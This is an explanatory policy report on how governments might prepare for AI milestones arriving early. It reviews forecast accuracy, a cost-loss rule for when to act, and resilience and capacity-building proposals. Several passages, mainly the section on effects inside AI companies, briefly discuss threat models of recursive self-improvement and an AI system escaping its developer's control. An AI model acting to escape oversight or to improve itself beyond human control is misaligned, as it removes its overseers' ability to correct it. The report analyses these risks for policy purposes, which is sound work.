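# Preparing governments for AI milestones that arrive earlier than expected

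## What counts as an early milestone and how to decide when to act

Artificial intelligence (AI) may take over scientific research, AI research or much paid work sooner than governments and companies have planned for. Preparing means choosing measures in advance, deciding what evidence should trigger them, and knowing how long they take to work. People who study the issue disagree widely about when and how to act. Some would wait for evidence of harm and strengthen society's defences in the meantime. Some would build expertise inside government before writing rules, and some would set the conditions for restrictions now. Others would immediately slow the most advanced development, or stop it and negotiate afterwards.

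### The milestones

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would rival those of the Industrial Revolution. It is a poor milestone to watch for because those effects would be well under way before anyone could measure them. Three narrower milestones are easier to date.

Automated science means AI systems doing most of the work of producing new results in a field, from choosing an approach to checking the answer. It can reach one field years before another, because a computer can check a proof in minutes while a drug trial takes years. Automated AI research means AI systems designing, building and testing new AI systems, partly or fully without people. Broad task automation means AI that can do most of the tasks in many occupations at a competitive cost.

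Automated AI research deserves separate treatment from the rest of science because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then help build the next. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a paper on warning signs of transformative AI, proposes looking for "canaries", milestones that underpin several others. Automated AI research is an obvious candidate because it could bring the other two milestones forward.

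Estimates of when an AI milestone will arrive depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists a dozen competing terms for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and superintelligence. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some AI researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated when machines could fully take over human occupations. The first question produced an even chance by 2047 and the second an even chance by 2116, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart.

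The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much tighter definition. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The paper defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. This definition requires wider coverage than broad task automation but allows a higher price, so a system costing four times as much as a worker would count as AGI even though it might displace hardly anyone.

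The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone for automated AI research called the Automated Coder. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

A milestone is early if it arrives before forecasters expected it or before institutions are ready for it. Readiness depends on how long it takes to pass laws, set up inspectorates and develop technical safeguards. If AI companies fully automate their research in 2028, exactly when some of their leaders expect, governments might still have no relevant measures in force. The milestone would then be early in the second sense, even though it matched those leaders' forecasts.

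Most of the European experts surveyed in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of the future of European AI governance, expected AI to develop faster than governments can regulate it over the next decade. One pointed out that the EU's AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and premature. For policy, the most important sense of "early" is "before governments are ready", though forecasts influence how much anyone invests in readiness.

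### How forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly.

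| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| First AI solution to an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
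| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | 90 billion dollars (superforecasters) | 100 billion dollars by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Todd attributes the missed forecasts to two mistakes. The first was often to forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, at a time in early 2025 when nobody knew whether the faster progress would last. The second was to expect benchmark scores to rise in a straight line. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so low scores climb much faster than a straight line would suggest.

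AI reached milestones in mathematics earlier than most forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of 2027 at 7%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. AI has since done this, which is consistent with a 60% forecast, but it did so 14 years before the deadline.

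AI progress has continued to outpace the panel's forecasts. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. By May 8, three days before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

Bold predictions with short deadlines have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the loudest public claims about AI. Five had come due by September 2026, and one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five claims chosen because they were loud are a poor sample, and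 in a ledger of this kind a prediction that comes true three months late counts the same as one that never does. Both records fit Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, lets readers compare actual progress with a whole trajectory. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to about 75% in July. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

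Forecasts of AI capabilities have therefore erred mostly in one direction, while forecasts for the wider economy have hardly leaned either way. A government that tracks benchmarks has been surprised repeatedly, even though GDP and employment have moved roughly as forecast.

### Why current forecasts range from 2028 to 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the latest of the prominent dates. Its median expert put the chance of AGI, as defined above, arriving before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives this century, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI is very roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

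The same experts also estimated how AI would compare with historical technologies by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. That adds up to a 70% chance of AI at least matching electricity by 2040, a decade before the median date for AGI. These forecasts suggest that governments are likely to come under pressure before 2050.

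METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, arrives at a much earlier date for a narrower milestone. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, models a loop between research and the tools of research:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

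Here *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *S′* is its rate of improvement, *L* is human research labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. As *f* rises, human researchers concentrate on the remaining 1 − *f* of the tasks, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − *f*). Their effective labour is doubled when half the tasks are automated and multiplied by 100 when 99% are. The extra research makes software more efficient. Better software and more computing power then make AI more capable, which raises *f* further. The fraction *f* follows an S-shaped curve, σ, and passes one half when effective computing power, *CS*, reaches *E*. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and *v* sets how readily capability turns into automation.

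Kwa's model starts with 25–50% of tasks automated in January 2026, and its median forecast passes 99% in 2032. Some assumptions are deliberately cautious, such as that AI never automates 100% of tasks and never gains superhuman judgement about which experiments to run. But the parameters are, in Kwa's words, "basically educated guesses", the work took about 15 hours, and Kwa doubts that anyone could test the model against the past, because there was so little automation before 2025. Only β and *v* change the 2032 date much, and both would have to be unfavourable to push it beyond 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

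Company leaders' estimates are earlier still. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, noted in August 2026 that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had estimated full automation of AI research by 2028. Todd's rule of thumb would turn a two-year forecast into a range of two to six years, or 2028 to about 2032, which reaches Kwa's median. This calculation is rough, because a correction learned from six-month predictions may not hold over longer periods.

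These dates conflict less than they seem to, because they are forecasts for different milestones. AI could do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032 and still fall short of the best professionals in law, medicine or management for years afterwards. How many years depends on how automated AI research affects the speed of everything else, and experts disagree about that. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, started from this disagreement. Some researchers expect the resulting acceleration to transform the economy, and others doubt it will. IFP considers it possible that full automation would only keep the present trend going.

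### Acting too early or too late

Uncertainty on this scale presents governments with a problem that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Governments that act early have poor information, but if they wait, companies, customers and armed forces may already have built the technology into what they do. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that legal institutions are structurally slower than technology, which makes acting too late the easier mistake to make.

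The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting can leave society exposed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers to the report.

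*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harms of delay often multiply as they feed on one another, while the burdens of early action, such as an extra safeguard after a worrying test, only add up. Where that is true, acting early on incomplete information is the better bet. The argument holds for safeguards of that kind. It is less convincing for a measure that blocks a technology outright, since the cures and growth that people forgo can also compound, or for a new regulator that remains after the reasons for it have gone.

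Leaders may also delay for reasons that have little to do with costs. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which uses Pearl Harbor as its case, models an analyst who must choose when to alert a leader. Leaders generally prefer to postpone commitment until it is essential, which gives the analyst a reason to hold back the warning. In the model, alerts can be premature but not false. Calls for more evidence can serve the same preference for delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that similar language helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. It proposes that the first rules on AI should produce evidence by helping people to identify and study the risks. This would give governments better information, provided the evidence arrives before the milestone.

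### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have worked with a simple version of this decision for about a century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes it using the example of a road authority deciding whether to grit. Gritting costs *C* whatever the weather. Not gritting costs *L* if ice forms and nothing otherwise. If the probability of ice is *p*, not gritting costs *pL* on average, so gritting saves money on average when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

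Most precautions prevent only part of the harm. Let *e* be the share of the loss that a measure prevents. Acting then costs *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* on average, against *pL* for not acting, and the rule becomes: act when

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

Richardson states the same result in words, describing *C*/*L* as the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting can prevent. This ratio is often low in practice. Studies have put it at 0.125 for winter road-gritting, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.02–0.05 for protecting orchards. A sensible grower therefore acts on warnings that usually turn out to be wrong, and a false alarm does not show that the decision to act was a bad one.

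Suppose, purely for illustration, that an early milestone nobody has prepared for would cause a loss of 50 units.

| Cost of the measure | Act above this probability if it prevents the whole loss (*e* = 1) | Act above this probability if it prevents half (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 20 | 40% | 80% |

The cheap measure is worth taking even if an early milestone seems very unlikely. The expensive one is worth taking only if the chance of an early milestone is at least close to even, or nearly certain if the measure only half works. If it prevents less than 40% of the loss, it isn't worth taking however likely the milestone is, because it costs more than it could save.

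The five views of preparation can be roughly ordered by the size of *C*. People who would respond to evidence and build resilience favour measures that are useful anyway, such as better cyber-defence. After subtracting those side benefits, the net cost may be zero or less, in which case no forecast is needed to justify the measure. They would leave restrictions with a high *C* until evidence has raised *p*. Government capacity is also cheap. IFP recommends at least 84 million dollars a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The money would mainly improve the estimate of *p* and raise *e* for whatever the government does next. Advocates of agreed triggers accept that high-*C* measures should wait for a high probability, but they want to settle, before anyone has a stake in the result, which measurements will count as having reached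 it.

Slowing frontier development now has an immediate *C* closer to 20 than to 1, so its supporters must think that *p* is already high or that the loss is much greater than 50. Stopping first and negotiating afterwards has the largest *C*, and makes sense under the rule only if one also believes that a halt would prevent most of the loss and that measures with a smaller *C* would prevent very little.

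Two people can therefore share a forecast and still end up at opposite ends of this range. At a probability of 10%, the measure costing 20 fails the test if the loss is 50, because its threshold is 40%. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold drops to 2% and the measure passes easily. Much of the argument over AI policy is about *L* and *e*, even though it sounds like an argument about dates.

### Where the rule breaks down

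Richardson's result holds for reliable probabilities. A weather service can check whether it rained on 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance, and correct itself if it did not. Nobody can check forecasts of transformative AI this way. Murphy and colleagues found that the variation in their panel's forecasts came in roughly equal parts from each expert's own uncertainty and from disagreement between experts. If nobody can defend a probability range narrower than 5% to 60%, the measure costing 1 is justified across the whole range, but whether the one costing 20 is justified depends on which end is right. The record since 2024 is a reason to lean towards the higher end for capabilities, but it covers only 18 months and forecasters have started to adjust.

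The costs and losses may be just as unclear. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on warnings of tipping points in complex systems, says the hypothesis that people can quantify the costs and benefits of acting on a warning needs testing. It also notes that a skilful warning is useless unless a decision-maker can respond to it.

Irreversible losses raise a different problem. The basic rule minimises average expense over many occasions. A road authority that guesses wrong tonight can try again tomorrow, but a society may meet each AI milestone only once. Richardson replaces money with utility, a measure of how much the outcomes matter to the person deciding, so anyone averse to risk acts at a lower probability than *C*/*L*. This works for large losses, but it fails if someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, because the threshold then falls to zero for every precaution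 with any effect, including precautions that contradict each other. Some precautions are also hard to reverse. IFP warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that others are likely to misuse, and a single number for *C* hides that risk.

Long lead times are the biggest problem with using the rule to decide when to act. Richardson assumes that the consequences stay the same over time, but a measure that takes years to come into force loses value while a government waits. Suppose again that a restriction costs 20 and would prevent the whole loss of 50 if it were in force when the milestone arrived. The threshold is 40%, but suppose that by the time the probability reaches that level, there is only an even chance of getting the restriction into force soon enough. Its expected *e* is now 0.5, which raises the threshold to 80%. Further waiting raises *p* but lowers *e*, so acting can go from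 too early to too late without ever meeting the test.

One solution is to split the measure into stages. Drafting the law, hiring the inspectors and testing the equipment might cost 1 of the 20, and doing that work early keeps *e* high for the rest. The government can then delay its decision on the expensive part and still be able to act later.

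## The case for responding to evidence and building resilience

The cost-loss rule needs a probability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a way of preparing that depends much less on one. The three study AI and its effects on society at Princeton and Stanford, and wrote the essay to launch a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities.

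This puts them at odds with anyone who expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Many AI company leaders expect this, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing capabilities down. Kapoor and colleagues also reject the opposite habit of treating existing institutions as fixed and making technology fit them. In medicine, for example, they agree with sceptics who doubt that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases because clinical trials take years, but they also ask how regulators could make trials faster.

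### Capability is not impact

Narayanan and Kapoor had laid the groundwork in April 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They distinguish four stages, each with its own limits on speed. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use through society.

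Electrification shows how slow the last stage can be. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from swapping in electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Development can also be slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, data and better software, but this took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how far developers could scale up each round.

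Broad figures on AI access and use can hide how few people use particular capabilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

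If benefits and harms arise when people use AI, governments can intervene at many points between a new model and its effects, and have less reason to worry about the speed of development. That conclusion depends on adoption staying slow where errors are dangerous. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and named the adoption rate as a measure to watch. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Labour-market data up to spring 2026 suggested that adoption across the whole economy was still slow, but it could be fast in the few places where a failure would do the most damage.

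### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

On this view, benchmarks make AI look closer to transforming work than it is because they favour tasks with clear answers. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates in the American bar exam. The exam rewards recall, which language models are good at, whereas preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no single correct answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

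Their best evidence comes from AI research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

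The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with over half the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. A second run on one of the papers, using another company's model and software, reproduced nearly every failure.

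Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already chosen their own approach to the question. The models also date from mid-2026. One round of tests can't show whether a gap is growing, so the group plans to repeat them. A separate test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It examined whether frontier models could match a training technique that human researchers had recently found and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's performance gain.

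However, the two kinds of task are not clearly separate. Owen and Bye's models did badly even though they had a measurable result to improve. AI has solved famous mathematical problems that needed new ideas as well as a checkable proof.

### Acting without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy. Forecasters of AI risk have no set of similar past events to work from, as insurers do for car crashes, and no precise model, as poker players do in the rules of the game. People's estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also uncertain whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk. Restricting powerful models might prevent a disaster, or it might leave society dependent on a few companies whose failures spread everywhere. On this argument, *p*, *L* and *e* are all too poorly known for the cost-loss rule to be useful.

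Supporters of this approach favour policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By this reasoning, requiring a licence to develop AI needs a stronger justification than funding cyber-defence, because the requirement restricts what people may do.

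Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is resilience. Most of the measures they list would help in any future: protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early-warning systems and shielding whistleblowers. Others, such as releasing models openly and spreading authority over several regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously and staying ready to change course. But changing course would do little about open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Resilience therefore helps under either forecast only if it excludes open releases. Even then, the remaining measures may be far from enough in the worst case.

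### What resilience means in practice

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan answered the writer Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of slow economic change but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes how societies coped with earlier digital threats. When worms began to spread across the internet, software makers improved browsers and operating systems, patched faster and paid outsiders to report flaws, without governments rationing computers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of IFP's August report, Fist, Khan and colleagues assign measures of this kind to agencies and give some of the costs.

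| Area | Measure | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Use frontier AI to find and patch flaws in open-source code over three years | AI companies, code maintainers and industry |
| Cybersecurity | Translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code into a safer programming language | A dedicated research organisation |
| Cybersecurity | Probe the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do | Security professionals, with AI tools and public incentives |
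| Biosecurity | Screen customers and orders for synthetic DNA | DNA suppliers, under a law passed by Congress |
| Biosecurity | Sequence samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics to spot new pathogens | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for $80 million a year |
| Biosecurity | Stockpile respirators and keep factories ready to make medical supplies | Congress, through sustained funding |
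| Public institutions | Require incident reports and protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers | Legislators |
| Public institutions | Run early-warning systems and pass threat information to those who need it | Government agencies working together |

The case is strongest in cybersecurity. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. They became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions do harm, as when 15-year-olds could for a time bring down major websites.

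Biosecurity is harder. Fist and colleagues argue that biological attacks are cheaper and quicker to mount than defences are to build. They also argue that AI helps attackers more, because attackers mainly lack knowledge, while defenders mainly lack factories and equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill. But AI models have kept improving on tests of practical laboratory knowledge, so controls on materials and equipment look like the more durable protection.

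Resilience also takes a long time to build. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues estimated that the United States had about four months before Chinese organisations could widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The patching programme would take three years, and the translation project would aim to secure the most important code before 2030. A government that waits for evidence of a particular threat before starting work like this will probably finish too late.

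Funding for resilience is less scarce than it was. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But Kapoor and Narayanan see weak government as a bigger obstacle than lack of funds. Resilience needs laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. This is awkward for their position, because the US government is worse at building resilience, the gentler policy, than at imposing restrictions. They want to fix the government, which is sensible but would take a long time.

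### What markets can be left to do

One argument for patience is that companies have their own reasons to keep AI under control, since a product that makes expensive mistakes loses customers. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and came to lead the industry. Cruise moved faster, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

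Early regulation can also cause harm by fixing categories before anyone knows how people will use the technology. Classing all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk, for instance, would put software that reads scanned forms under the same rules as software that decides whom to insure or hire.

Even so, regulators helped discipline the self-driving market, since they could revoke a licence and did. Narayanan and Kapoor list many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, in which companies competed by cutting safety until regulation held them responsible for the harm. Their modern example is social media. A car crash is easy to trace to a car, but researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms affect society, so the companies behind them face few consequences for any harm.

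Governments can therefore leave early choices to markets where harm is visible, traceable and expensive for whoever caused it. Markets give much weaker protection where a company could impose a catastrophe on everybody else. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a sufficiently large AI company might destroy civilisation before going out of business, and they give this as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

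### Evidence-based AI policy since 2024

The call to wait for evidence became a slogan in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Opponents said the bill rested on speculation. A group of academics that included Bommasani and Narayanan proposed a middle course, a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a dangerous capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate policy responses. It closely resembled the if-then commitments that AI companies were starting to adopt, which set out how a company will respond if a model reaches a stated threshold. Some people used the slogan to promote a constructive programme, while others used it as a respectable way to oppose any rule at all.

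California's governor vetoed the bill, but the approach survived. Bommasani became lead author of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which by Bommasani's account led to the first US laws on frontier AI. Bommasani also chaired work on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The US federal government has been slower. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research, even though people on both sides of the debate about catastrophic risk support all three.

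### If the evidence comes too late

One objection to responding to evidence is that the decisive evidence might be the disaster itself. A law passed in response would come too late to prevent it, and legislation can take two years.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments should build defences now and pass rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting. They want to hold back "extraordinary" interventions, which they identify by three features: restricting activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdening people who did not cause the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. The courts and the executive later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

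They also doubt that restrictions would buy much time. Nuclear non-proliferation works, up to a point, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think AI has no physical bottleneck as strict as that, and freely available models trail the best ones by only months. To be effective, controls would have to cover published research as well as companies, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could undo them.

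This is a good answer to misuse, because outsiders will eventually obtain the capability whatever the leading companies do. It is a weaker answer to a system that escapes its developer's control. For that risk, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the same downstream defences and on organisations testing AI in low-stakes work before trusting it with more. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might yet show the true risk to be zero. Research might equally show that the risk is real, and their policy would then work only if that evidence came in time.

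### If the effects begin inside AI companies

The slow diffusion of AI does not protect against effects that can occur without it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for attackers, who can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. The same is true of an AI company that uses its own models to build the next ones, because it is both the developer and the user, and its staff are eager adopters.

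There is now evidence that AI assistance is speeding up AI development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty.

In September, responding to a chart from Anthropic on the automation of its work, Narayanan argued that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. Individual scientists have been growing more productive for decades, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Researchers who all consult similar models may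 also converge on similar ideas. Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck because nobody can specify the work between tasks well enough to hand it to AI. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) likewise accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

METR's estimate challenges this answer because it concerns the pace of progress as well as the automation of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that benchmarks measure the kind of progress that can be checked, and that better software design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the AI system. But Narayanan also argues that true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If so, the same might be true of a dangerous acceleration, which counts against waiting for evidence.

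In a footnote to their 2025 guide, both conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Although both are leading advocates of not planning around milestones, Narayanan now regards one milestone, a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people, as the point where human control could break down. He thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

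The companies hold most of the evidence about how close that milestone is. Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Governments that intend to respond to evidence will need their own people who can see it.

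## The case for building government capacity before deciding on rules

Governments can hire people who understand AI companies' evidence, and obtain the legal power to ask for it, well before they decide how to act on it. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, turned this idea into a general strategy in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They propose that governments avoid restricting AI companies in the short term and use the time to become competent enough to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

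### Radical optionality

The essay rests on four assumptions. Transformative AI might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Institutions capable of that oversight take years to build, so a government that starts building them only once the technology exists will be too late.

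A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay lists a fifth assumption, that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance. Without it, the other four could support a temporary ban almost as well as temporary restraint in making rules, because a ban would also give governments time to build institutions. The full essay instead relies on what Winter and Bullock admit is a rough heuristic, that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. They add that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. Someone who thinks AI is an exception to the heuristic can still support building capacity while opposing restraint in making rules.

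Most of the recommended measures are ways to get information. Reporting requirements would make companies send sensitive details to a government agency in confidence, and transparency requirements would make them publish the rest. Outside audits would follow once both were working. A federal whistleblower law would protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. This matters because a company could probably have legally released, without warning anyone, a model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws.

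Governments would also test models themselves, support independent evaluators, share findings with allies, and set security standards to protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model. They would hire faster and keep a reserve corps of private-sector experts for emergencies. Congress would leave state AI laws in place until it had a replacement.

Winter and Bullock also want definitions that regulators can update. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it understates the total cost. Even so, changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

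### The Institute for Progress's programme

IFP's August 2026 report applies similar reasoning to automated AI research. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP concluded that the evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation. It found that claims about the resulting risks rest more on qualitative argument, but thought this was enough to justify preparing.

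IFP's report makes 23 recommendations in seven areas and sets five criteria for anything a government does now. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and it should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks never materialise. It should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

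| Area | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies share data on how far AI does their research, and Congress requires disclosure about risks and incidents |
| Government capacity | Congress expands CAISI, the White House divides up agencies' roles, and intelligence agencies watch foreign AI more closely |
| Risk management | CAISI writes guidelines for very rapid improvement in AI, including if-then commitments |
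| Verification | Government and industry develop ways to check how others use AI chips |
| Resilience | Agencies strengthen cyber-defence and biosecurity |
| The US lead | The government tightens chip controls, protects model weights and makes it easier to build power supplies and data centres |
| International cooperation | The United States works on guidelines with China, and national AI institutes work together |

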